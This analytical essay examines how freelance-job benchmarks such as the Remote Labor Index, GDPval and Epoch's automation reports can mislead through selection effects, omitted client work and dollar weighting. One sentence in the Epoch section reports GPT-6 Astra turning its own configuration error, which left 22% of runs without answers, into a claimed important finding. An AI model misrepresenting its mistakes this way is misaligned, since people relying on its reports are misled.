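A bug that nobody ever fixes has no payout, so a benchmark like SWE-Lancer can't include it, however much the client raised the price. Leaving out such bugs creates a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the tasks in a set and the work they represent. A score can therefore be accurate for the tasks in the set but misleading about freelance work, or about work in general. To judge how misleading it is, an evaluator has to find out what kinds of work were left out.

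### From all work to a graded task

Work passes through six filters before it enters a benchmark built from marketplace jobs. In this table, "higher" means that the remaining jobs are probably easier for AI than the lost ones, so the score is higher than it would be without the filter:

| Work that remains | What the filter removes | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced work | Tasks that depend on inside knowledge or daily contact with colleagues | Higher |
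| Posted jobs | Jobs that clients give to someone they know, or do themselves with AI | Higher or lower |
| Filled jobs | Vague or underpaid postings, and projects the client gives up on | Probably higher |
| Completed jobs | Jobs that a freelancer started and couldn't finish | Higher |
| Jobs whose owner will share them | Confidential work, and work the freelancer isn't proud of | Unclear |
| Jobs that can be graded | Work that needs live systems, long waits or talks with the client | Depends on the grading rules |

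A model's score can rise or fall depending on which jobs are posted. If the café owner phones the freelancer who repaired his booking form and asks her to add gift vouchers, the job is never posted. She already knows his website, while a model would have to learn about it from a brief. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) argues that AI is pushing remote work toward networks of people who trust each other, which would take more of these jobs off the marketplace. But if the owner writes his menu descriptions with ChatGPT, the marketplace loses a job that AI can do.

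Together, the filters can remove most of the work. On the platform Stanton and Thomas studied, clients hired about 1,100 workers for every 5,600 hourly jobs they posted. About 86% of vWorker's projects succeeded, and the Remote Labor Index team kept fewer than half of the projects it bought. These rates come from different markets and years, but if all three applied to one platform, and the team kept 40% of the projects it bought, about seven of every 100 posted jobs would end up in the benchmark.

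### Why firms outsource some tasks and keep others

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly to avoid the costs of buying on a market, which include finding a seller, agreeing on terms and checking the result. Oliver Williamson developed this idea into transaction-cost theory, which predicts that a firm keeps work in-house when the work depends on knowledge useful only to that firm, or when nobody can write down in advance everything the seller should do.

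A firm outsources a task when

*p* + *t* < *m*

where *p* is the seller's price, *t* is the cost of finding, briefing and checking the seller, and *m* is the cost of doing the work inside the firm. Suppose the café owner values his time at $30 an hour. He can describe the fault in the booking form in two sentences and test the repair from his phone, so *t* is about $15. With the freelancer's $150, the repair costs him $165. Learning to do it himself would take 16 hours, or $480.

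He also spends two hours a week on the staff rota, which costs him $60. He could pay a freelancer $25 to do it, but he would still spend an hour and a half explaining who has exams and who can't open the café alone, and then correcting the mistakes. That time adds $45, for a total of $70, so he keeps doing the rota himself.

Studies of manufacturing support the theory. Kirk Monteverde and David Teece examined 133 car components in 1982 and found that Ford and General Motors were more likely to make a part themselves if it took more engineering effort to develop. Scott Masten's 1984 study of an aerospace contractor found that the company tended to make parts in-house if they were both complex and specific to its own design. Freelance services such as logo design may follow the same pattern, but they differ from manufactured parts in many ways.

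Some evidence on office work comes from *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), an interview in which Hayden Brown said that firms are breaking jobs into "atomic units of work" and spending more on flexible workers. Upwork profits from both changes. It also has an AI agent that helps clients write job descriptions and interview applicants. Such tools lower *t*, so work that was once too awkward to outsource may start to appear in marketplace records.

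Outsourced work should be easier for AI than the work firms keep, because if a client can explain a task to a stranger, an evaluator can usually explain it to a model. But firms also outsource work that nobody on staff has the skill to do, such as 3D animation, and models may be poor at it too. GDPval, which includes plenty of salaried office work, has produced much higher scores than the Remote Labor Index. The two sets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason not to assume that outsourced work is always easier.

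### What the Remote Labor Index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories in which Upwork lists jobs and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test. One freelancer had to be able to finish a project alone, which ruled out project management. They also excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, or using the client's live services, such as testing a website. Much of this work would probably be harder for models than a self-contained project, so leaving it out raises the score. Customer support may be an exception, since many of its questions are routine.

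Another rule excludes work whose results take time to judge. A client who pays for search engine optimization wants the site to rank higher in a few months, and an evaluator with 20 minutes can't check that. It is hard to guess whether this rule raises or lowers the score. A model can produce the web pages quickly, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they would attract visitors.

Excluding writing lowers the score. Mazeika and colleagues removed content writing and related categories because AIs could already complete many of the projects, which would provide little information. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to track progress, since tasks that every model passes can't distinguish between models, but it is a poor way to estimate how much remote work AI can do, because it removes work because AI can do it. The team applied the rule only to whole categories and did not remove individual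 projects from other categories just because a model had solved them.

A less obvious exclusion, of some programming work, probably lowers the score too, because writing code is one of the things current models do best. Evaluators view every deliverable in a web-based program, so the team dropped desktop applications. It gives back-end development, the server side of a website, as another example of work that is hard to evaluate there.

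The number of eligible categories is uncertain. The paper's main text gives 43 and an appendix gives 45, but the appendix also names 18 excluded categories, which leaves 46 of the 64. The team says it excluded most of the four legal categories but names only two, so a third may be missing from the list, which would bring the total to 45. The difference is too small to affect the score much, but anyone repeating the sampling needs the exact list.

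The losses after this step are larger. According to the paper, the finished set covers 23 categories, about half of the eligible ones. None of Upwork's five IT and networking categories appears in it, although none is among the named exclusions. The same is true of bookkeeping, virtual assistance and both of Upwork's AI categories. The published rules don't explain these gaps, so the gaps must come from who answered the job posts, what those people chose to sell or what the later reviews removed.

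Category names can also mislead. "Language Tutoring & Interpretation" is in the finished set, although the rules exclude tutoring. The category could still supply a project with a fixed deliverable, such as a deck of flashcards, but such a project would represent very little of what language tutors do.

### The comparison with Upwork

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering slightly changed the mix of projects, but they describe the result as highly representative of remote knowledge work. They base this partly on the average completion time, which matches that of the 275 Upwork jobs from 60 freelancers.

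Jobs by the same freelancer tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than 275 unrelated jobs would. If *m* is the number of jobs per freelancer and ρ is the correlation between the lengths of two jobs by the same person, the equivalent number of unrelated jobs is about

275 / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ)

With *m* at 4.6 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, that is about 130 jobs. This may be enough for a rough average, but freelance jobs vary so much in length that a few very long ones can change it a lot.

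The main problem is that two sets of jobs can have the same average length but contain different work, and adding more jobs would not fix this. A month of bookkeeping and a month of animation both fit an average of 29 hours. The paper compares types of work, but for Upwork it has an AI model classify the names of the 64 categories, so a category with ten jobs counts as much as one with ten thousand. Mazeika and colleagues note that the real distribution of jobs leans more toward software. A better test would draw a random sample of jobs from Upwork's records and count how many pass each rule.

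### Adjusting the score for excluded work

An evaluator who knew how much work the rules exclude, and how well AI does on it, could correct the score:

adjusted score = (1 − *e*) · *s* + *e* · *x*

Here *s* is the published score, *e* is the excluded share of the target work and *x* is the AI's success rate on that share. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that the rules exclude a tenth of the target work, mostly writing, and that Fable 5 would succeed on 80% of it:

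0.9 × 15.8% + 0.1 × 80% = 22.2%

Only the 15.8% is a real measurement. Different guesses give different results:

| Hypothetical excluded work | Share of target work | AI success rate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10% | 80% | 22.2% |
| Writing, with a less capable AI | 10% | 50% | 19.2% |
| Work with clients and teams | 30% | 5% | 12.6% |
| Writing at 80%, and work with clients and teams at 5% | 40% | 80% and 5% | 19.0% |

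An evaluator who doesn't know the AI's success rate on the excluded jobs can still calculate limits on the adjusted score. If the rules exclude a tenth of the work, the adjusted score must be between 14.2% (when the AI fails all the excluded work) and 24.2% (when it completes all of it). If they exclude half, the limits are 7.9% and 57.9%. The gap between the limits equals the excluded share, so measuring that share is worthwhile even if nobody tests a model on the excluded jobs.

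The adjustment has the largest relative effect on low scores. With the same hypothetical tenth and 80%, Manus's October 2025 score roughly quadruples, from 2.5% to 10.3%, while Claude Fable 5.2's rises from 41.3% to 45.2%.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the October results that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond AI agents. The exclusion of writing doesn't overturn that conclusion, because the adjusted score would have reached 50% only if work on which AI succeeds 80% of the time had made up about 61% of the target. But the 2.5% figure is not an estimate of the share of remote work that AI could do at the time.

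### OpenAI and Upwork's study of freelance demand

A correction based on last year's market may be wrong this year, because the mix of work that clients post is changing. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* announced a joint study with Upwork. The study compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do, and examines how demand for freelance work shifts as AI use grows. It reports that client requests for AI have spread to more types of work and that projects now combine tasks differently.

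The study also puts numbers on the pattern in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by comparing AI-related jobs with other jobs in the same subcategory and month. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an Indian news site's account of the study, gives these differences:

| Measure | Jobs compared | AI-related jobs against others |
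|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | Posted jobs | About 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the offered hourly rate | Posted jobs | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | Hourly contracts where someone worked | About 41% more |

The data for these comparisons run to April 2026, and the researchers removed the top 1% of posted prices so that a few huge budgets wouldn't dominate. Budgets and rates come from postings, many of which never lead to a hire, while hours come only from contracts where a freelancer did some work, so multiplying the rate by the hours to get earnings per job would mix two groups of jobs.

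The differences are associations, so they don't show that adding AI to a given job makes it worth 52% more. A client who mentions AI in a posting may run a larger company or need a more ambitious product, and might have just as high a budget without AI.

Both companies have a stake in the subject, since OpenAI sells the AI tools and Upwork earns money when clients hire people. Upwork also has an arrangement with OpenAI to offer AI training certifications, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson. A finding that AI makes freelance projects larger suits both companies better than a finding that it makes freelancers unnecessary. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and few outsiders could have obtained the same records, but independent researchers should check them if Upwork allows it.

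### How a fixed task set drifts from the market

Clients seem to be doing many simple jobs with AI instead of posting them. In an early study of 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023, demand for jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21% compared with manual-intensive jobs after ChatGPT's launch (The Decoder, *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*).

More recent counts suggest that the decline is steepest for entry-level work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, says that entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell another 29.3%, while the whole market fell 19.1%. These raw counts reflect every reason clients had for posting less, so the gap between the two declines is better evidence about simple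 jobs than the 29.3% alone.

Upwork's CEO has told investors that AI reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to IT Business Net. The median project in the Remote Labor Index costs $200, so at least half of its projects are in that range. If the prices follow a log-normal distribution, about 73% of them are.

The median price of freelance work can change when the mix of jobs changes. On the Polish platform Useme, the number of copywriting contracts fell by 12% in the year to September 2026 while their median value rose by more than 22%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*. This could have happened without copywriters raising their prices. If five jobs cost $50, $80, $100, $150 and $300, the median is $100. If the two cheapest disappear, the median rises to $150 even though the remaining clients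 pay the same as before.

Losing the cheapest contracts could account for the whole increase on Useme. If copywriting prices were as widely spread as those in the Remote Labor Index, removing the cheapest 12% of contracts would raise the median by about 26%. If the spread were narrower, the effect would be smaller, and larger projects or higher rates would have to account for some of the increase.

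In other kinds of work, AI seems to increase the number of jobs and reduce the price of each. Upwork (2026) reports that contract starts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings from this work rose by about 65%. An evaluator who still used a 2025 price for such a job would overstate what clients now pay.

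Clients may also be choosing freelancers differently. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% and moved toward cheaper freelancers. The posted hourly rate became more useful for predicting who gets hired, while education, job history and ratings became less useful. So while the smallest jobs are leaving the market, a newer payout for the same work in these categories could be lower simply because clients are choosing freelancers who charge less per hour.

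Drift can lower an AI's score even when its capability hasn't changed. Suppose a market has 40 simple jobs and 60 complex ones, and AI can complete 70% of the simple jobs and 10% of the complex ones. The AI scores 34% on a benchmark with the same mix. Clients then start doing half of the simple jobs themselves with AI, which leaves 20 simple jobs and 60 complex ones on the market. On a new sample of the market, the AI scores 25%.

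Both scores are correct. AI can do 34% of the old market's work and 25% of the work clients still pay people to do. The old tasks are the right ones for measuring how much AI has changed since the benchmark began, but measuring how exposed today's freelancers are to AI requires new tasks.

An old task set also can't include kinds of work that appeared after it was made. AI-related work on Upwork is worth roughly $330 million a year, according to IT Business Net. That is about 9% of the platform's annual total if the second quarter of 2026, when $966 million passed through it, was a typical quarter.

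Sampling new jobs each year would keep a benchmark closer to the market, but it would also make the tasks harder and the scores easy to misread. Edgecliffe-Johnson reports that some clients' AI agents have begun posting jobs on Upwork for tasks they can't complete, though they have had little success hiring so far. Human clients may do the same after a chatbot fails at a task. If this becomes common, a growing share of each year's sample will be work that AI has already failed at, and the score could stay low for years while AI takes over more of the jobs that clients used to post. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping the old tasks, adding a new sample drawn under the same rules, and reporting the two scores separately.

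## Accounting for client work that the tasks leave out

When evaluators turn a freelance job into a benchmark task, they leave out some of the work the client paid for. The payout covered everything the freelancer did to reach an acceptable result, which usually included asking questions, exchanging messages and making corrections. The model receives a finished brief and has to produce only a single deliverable, but the evaluators still price the task at the full payout.

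### What the payment covers

Suppose the café owner pays his freelancer $1,000 to let customers buy gift vouchers on his website. The job takes her 20 hours:

| Work | What she does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what he wants | Asks how vouchers should work, including points he hasn't considered | 1.5 |
| Proposing | Describes her plan and names a price | 0.5 |
| Clarifying | Asks what happens if a customer loses a voucher | 0.5 |
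| Building the page | Writes and tests the code | 14 |
| Revising | Changes the design after he sees it | 1.5 |
| Coordinating | Gets account details from his payment company | 1 |
| Handing over | Shows the staff how to redeem a voucher | 0.5 |
| Fixing later faults | Repairs an email that stops arriving in the second week | 0.5 |

She also accepts the blame if something goes wrong. That takes no time when the job goes well, but if a page charges customers twice, she could have to give a refund and could get a bad review.

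An evaluator's brief for this job might specify that vouchers cost $10 to $200, expire after two years and arrive by email. The owner had not thought about expiry dates until the freelancer asked. A model given this brief and a copy of the website has to do only the 14 hours of building, but it is credited with the full $1,000 if its page passes the tests.

The size of the omission varies between benchmarks. Upwork's researchers kept only jobs that a freelancer could complete without substantial follow-up questions, so clarifying was probably a small part of those payouts. Expensify expects freelancers to explain their approach before they write any code, but SWE-Lancer's coding tasks require only the code. In the Remote Labor Index, the team edited the briefs after the projects had ended, so a brief may include decisions that the client made halfway through. (Leaving out whole categories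 of work with client contact is a separate problem, because it affects which jobs have a price at all.)

A finished brief can also put the model at a disadvantage, because the freelancer could phone the client about an unclear sentence, while the model has to guess. This may partly explain why feedback from freelancers raised completion rates in Upwork's tests. So the same benchmark can overstate the price of the work a model did and understate how often it would succeed if it could talk to the client.

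### Why clients leave briefs unfinished

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis argued in 2001 that buyers often deliberately leave contracts incomplete, because a detailed design costs money to write. The buyer weighs that cost against the cost of changing the work later.

For example, a short description of the vouchers takes the café owner half an hour, or $15 at his $30 an hour, but leaves a 40% chance of a change that costs him $300. The expected total is $15 + $120 = $135. A full specification takes three hours and reduces the chance of a change to 5%, for a total of $90 + $15 = $105, so it is worth writing. If the full specification took six hours, the total would be $195, and he would do better to send the short description and let the freelancer work out the rest, which her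 price would then have to cover.

Bajari and Tadelis's theory predicts that buyers use fixed prices for simple work they can specify well, and pay costs as they arise for complex work. If freelance clients behave this way, the prices in a benchmark made only from fixed-price jobs cover less hidden specification work than the prices in one made from hourly jobs would.

In a 2014 study of highway paving contracts, Bajari, Tadelis and Stephanie Houghton estimated that the costs of adapting a contract after its award made up 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. Paving jobs come with detailed engineering plans, so a website with a two-sentence brief may need more adaptation, but changing a web page costs less than changing a road. The study supports the idea that bidders charge for incomplete plans, but it is weaker evidence of how much a freelancer charges for them.

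### How much time goes to other work

In a 2021 study, Carlos Toxtli, Siddharth Suri and Saiph Savage recorded 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers completing 40,903 tasks. They estimated that the workers spent 33% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks, messaging buyers and managing payments. Counting this time lowered the workers' median hourly wage from $3.76 to $2.83.

A freelancer with one $1,000 project searches for work less often than someone who does hundreds of tiny tasks, but spends more time on each client. The 33% also includes little or no revision or handover, because most tasks on the site are too small to need either.

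Salaried developers also spend much of their day on things other than code. André Meyer and colleagues analyzed 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft in 2019. On average, they reported spending about 15% of their workday writing new code, 14% fixing bugs and 8% testing. Meetings took another 15%, email 10% and specifications 4%. A benchmark limited to coding, bug fixing and testing would cover about 37% of that workday.

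Deducting the other 63% from a freelance price would be wrong because the 63% includes breaks, training and helping colleagues, which a client doesn't normally pay a freelancer for. Neither study covers fixed-price freelance projects, so neither gives the share an evaluator needs. The most direct way to get it is to ask freelancers to divide their hours by activity when they sell a finished project, and to check some of the answers against messages and time-tracking records.

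### GDPval with shorter prompts

Patwardhan and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to work out more of the assignment itself. They rewrote GDPval's prompts to leave out details such as where to find certain data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the deliverable. The new prompts averaged 42% as many tokens as the originals.

GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, according to the expert graders, and had particular trouble figuring out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the 220-task public subset, so its win rates don't match the main GDPval results and shouldn't be compared with them.

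The result shows that the full prompts spare the model some of the work. But GPT-5 may have done worse with the short prompts because it missed information in the files, or because the files lacked information it needed, such as the client's preferred format. In the second case, a professional would also have done worse, or would have asked for the information. Giving the short prompts to professionals would help separate these causes.

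Graders rated 89% of the ordinary prompts in the public subset as well-specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. They rated 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. This is evidence that GDPval's prompts are not unusually detailed or clear. But the ratings don't count the effort that went into a request before it reached the professional, and Patwardhan and colleagues write that finding out what to work on often takes effort in real jobs. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, communication between people, or proprietary software.

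Some newer tests include part of the missing work. In AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a model must choose which figures to use from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. OpenAI also has an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design, but longer assignments can still come with complete briefs.

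### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried giving models its employees' work with roughly the context that an employee would have. The idea began when one researcher, Anson Ho, tried to get AI agents to do his job. The agents failed all of his tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly and periodically checking how much AI has improved at them.

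Epoch's larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, tested six models on 11 tasks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

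Epoch graded the output with rubrics based on what it expects from its staff. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. It adds that all of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take an employee the most time. If Epoch had paid $1,000 for a task, output that met 65% of the rubric would not necessarily be worth $650, because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

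Some failures involved choices that a finished brief would have specified. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. If the brief had specified a sensible limit, Astra would not have made this mistake, and a grader would not have learned whether it could design the experiment. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a crowded chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

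The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. Models with openly available weights struggled even with the clearly defined work, according to Mantell and Stewart.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its own index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee.

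These reports are useful because they keep more of the job in the test, but 11 tasks from one research organization can't give a success rate for all office work. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The leaders' 65% average therefore leaves out some work that AI already does. It would have been about 68% if the chart task had stayed in with a full score and all 12 tasks had counted equally.

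The October results also don't show how much of the shortfall was due to missing context. Epoch could find out by rerunning the same tasks with complete briefs. Patwardhan and colleagues did the reverse, rerunning tasks with less context. A large improvement would mean that gathering context was the main obstacle, while a small one would suggest that the main obstacle was the work itself.

Measurements from inside OpenAI suggest that AI agents' success rates vary a lot even between technical jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. So an evaluator can't assume that coding will be the easy part of a job for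 a model. OpenAI sells these agents and made the estimates itself.

### Adjusting a $1,000 price

The voucher job cost $1,000, and six of its 20 hours, or 30%, went on work that the benchmark leaves out. If every hour has the same value, the price of the task that the model attempts is:

$1,000 × (1 − 0.30) = $700

This assumption may be wrong, because clients don't necessarily value all of a freelancer's hours equally. If *P* is the payout, *o* the share of hours spent on omitted work and *r* the value of an omitted hour relative to an included one, then:

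task price = *P* · (1 − *o*) / ((1 − *o*) + *r* · *o*)

With *r* at 1, this gives the $700. Finding out what the owner needs may take more experience than writing the code, which would make *r* greater than 1. Chasing the payment company for account details may take less, and *r* would be below 1. Part of the price may also be for accepting the risk of blame, which an evaluator would have to subtract before dividing the rest by hours:

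| Assumption | Price of the benchmark task |
|---|---|
| Omitted hours are worth half as much as the others | $824 |
| All hours are worth the same | $700 |
| $100 is for risk, and all hours are worth the same | $630 |
| Omitted hours are worth twice as much as the others | $538 |

The $100 for risk is a guess, and the right amount depends on the job. Experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's in GDPval and rated about 3% as catastrophic, which includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A client who hires a professional for medical or financial work may pay a good deal for someone to be answerable for such mistakes. The amount is probably close to zero for two Halloween advertisements.

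Another difficulty is that time spent on one part of a job affects how long the rest takes. The freelancer spent an hour and a half finding out what the owner wanted, and without that conversation the build might have taken 20 hours instead of 14. If so, the conversation was worth more than an hour and a half of pay, but a timesheet would record only the time it took.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to count time spent on proposals that didn't win. If the freelancer writes 20 proposals for each job she gets, at 15 minutes each, she spends five hours on them, most of it for clients who never pay her. Counting all five hours instead of the half hour in the table would raise the omitted share from 30% to about 43% and lower the task price to about $571 at equal hourly values.

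For an imputed price, the size of the deduction depends on what the estimated hours include. If a GDPval expert reported only the time spent producing the deliverable from the finished request, the price already excludes earlier meetings, and subtracting 30% would remove them twice. If the expert included those meetings, the deduction is appropriate, and the assumption of equal hourly value is easier to defend because an employee usually earns the same wage for meetings as for other work. The question to the experts should therefore specify which activities to count.

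## Weighting results by dollars, hours or task counts

Prices act only as weights in a model's score, which is its share of the total payout. Cutting the price of the voucher job from $1,000 to $700 changes the score only if the other tasks keep their prices. If an evaluator cut every price by 30%, the model's earnings and the total would both fall by 30%, and its share would stay the same.

### One formula, three scores

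Scores by count, by hours and by dollars all have the same form:

score = Σ(*w*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of task *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it doesn't. If the model tries a task several times, *s*ᵢ can be the share of attempts that succeed. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary pass rate, using hours as weights gives an hours-weighted score, and using prices gives a dollar-weighted score.

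Suppose a set has two tasks and a model solves only the contract review:

| Task | Hours | Hourly rate | Price | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews | 10 | $20 | $200 | No |
| Reviewing a contract | 2 | $100 | $200 | Yes |

The model scores 50% by count, 50% by dollars ($200 of $400) and 17% by hours (2 of 12). A model that solved only the transcription would also score 50% by count and by dollars, but 83% by hours.

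A score by task count depends on how the evaluator divides up the work. If the ten hours of transcription came as ten one-hour recordings, the set would have 11 tasks, and the model that solved only the contract review would score 9% by count. Its scores by hours and dollars would not change.

### How weighting changed the Remote Labor Index ranking

Mazeika and colleagues report the top half of the dollar-weighted formula as "dollars earned". The launch results from October 2025 include both of GPT-5's runs, and the project counts here come from the published rates:

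| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 | Average per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5, text commands | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5, graphical interface | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
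| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Manus leads on both measures. Grok 4 trails GPT-5's text-command run in dollars but ranks above it on the other measure. The dollar gap is only $322, so one more success at the average project price of $633 would have put Grok 4 ahead.

GPT-5's graphical run earned $858 from two projects, and Grok 4 earned the same amount from five. The match could be a coincidence, but $858 is an odd enough sum that a copying error is also possible. A list of the projects each agent completed would show which explanation is right.

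The automation rate and the dollar share also cover slightly different sets of projects, because about 12 projects have no price. If one of Grok 4's five successes is among them, the model's $858 comes from only four projects. A fair comparison would calculate both measures from the priced projects alone.

### When a few tasks decide the score

An agent that completed only the $22,500 project in the Remote Labor Index would score 0.4% by project count but about 16% by dollars, which is 13 times Manus's dollar share.

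The $22,500 project would greatly affect even a much better model's score. Suppose a model completes 38 projects, as Claude Fable 5 did, and they average $287, as Manus's did. It earns about $10,900, or 7.6% of the total. If one of the 38 is the $22,500 project instead of a typical one, the score rises to 23%. Two evaluators who agree about a single deliverable can therefore triple the score.

The effective sample size measures how much precision unequal weights cost. If a model solves each of *n* tasks independently with the same probability *p*, the variance of its pass rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With weights, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) · Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)². The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same variance:

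*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = *n* / (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The two versions are equal because Σ*w* is *n* times the mean, and Σ*w*² is *n* times the sum of the squared mean and the squared standard deviation.

Patwardhan and colleagues give a mean price of $391.44 for GDPval's 1,320 tasks and a standard deviation of $1,296.67. The CV is 3.31, so the prices carry the precision of 1,320 / (1 + 3.31²), or about 110 equally weighted tasks. The same calculation works for hours:

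| Set | Tasks | Effective size by dollars | Effective size by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, all tasks | 1,320 | 110 | 144 |
| GDPval, public tasks | 220 | 67 | 71 |
| Remote Labor Index, projects with the relevant figure | About 228 priced, 202 timed | About 23 | About 32 |

Mazeika and colleagues don't publish standard deviations, so the estimates for the Remote Labor Index assume that prices and hours follow a log-normal distribution. The largest price also sets a firm upper limit of 36 on the effective size by dollars, which is what it would be if the other 227 priced projects all cost the same.

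Weighting by hours loses nearly as much precision as weighting by dollars, because hours are spread almost as unevenly across tasks. Adding tasks doesn't necessarily help much. GDPval's full set has six times as many tasks as the public subset but only about 1.6 times the effective size by dollars. Much of the loss comes from the most expensive task, at $32,028.70. Without it, the effective size would be about 168.

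If a model solves half the tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points with 1,320 equally weighted tasks and about 9.3 points with 110. On the public subset, which GDPval's experts graded, a dollar-weighted score would have a margin of about 12 points. Patwardhan and colleagues weight tasks equally in their main score, which avoids the extra error from dollar weighting.

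An evaluator can reduce the loss when choosing tasks by drawing jobs from a marketplace with probability proportional to price, so that a $1,000 job is ten times as likely to enter the set as a $100 job. The unweighted pass rate on this sample then estimates the dollar-weighted score for the whole marketplace. If the task set is already fixed, the evaluator can at least report the score with and without the most expensive task. They can also cap the largest weights, but the result is then no longer a share of real money.

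### Bootstrapping an interval

The formula for effective sample size assumes that a model is equally likely to solve cheap and expensive tasks, which often isn't true. A bootstrap doesn't need this assumption. It estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of tasks by repeatedly sampling from the tasks already in the set:

1. List each task's price and result together.
2. Draw *n* tasks at random from the list of *n*, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
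3. Divide the price of the solved tasks in the draw by the price of all tasks in the draw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Sort the scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

The total in step 3 has to be the total for the drawn tasks, because a draw that contains the $22,500 project twice has much more money available than one that leaves it out.

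For the imaginary model that completed this project and 37 typical ones, about 37% of the draws would leave out the project and give a score of around 9%. Another 37% would include it once and give a score of around 23%. The rest would include it at least twice and give a score of around 33% or more. The 95% interval would therefore stretch from below 9% to above 33%, which is too wide to be much use. Manus failed the project, so each extra copy only adds to the money Manus didn't earn.

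An evaluator comparing two models should use the same draws for both and calculate the difference in score for each draw. If the models tend to succeed on the same tasks, the interval for the difference will be narrower than their separate intervals suggest.

To estimate the interval, the evaluator also has to draw whole tasks rather than individual comparisons. GDPval has nine comparisons for each public task, and comparisons of the same task are not independent. Treating all 1,980 as independent could make the interval up to three times too narrow.

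Mazeika and colleagues bootstrapped over projects to get 95% intervals for their Elo scores, but gave none for dollars earned. They used 100 draws, so each end of an interval depends on the two or three most extreme results. More draws would fix this with little extra computation, but would not make up for a shortage of successes. For an agent with two completed projects, about 13% of the draws would contain no success at all, and earnings in the rest would come only from the same two prices.

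### How a time horizon differs from a weighted average

METR's 50% time horizon also combines successes with human hours, but through a fitted curve instead of a weighted average. METR fits success against the logarithm of human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 50% success. The data come from running a model six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

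Two models can have the same hours-weighted score and very different curves. Suppose a set has 60 one-hour tasks and ten six-hour tasks:

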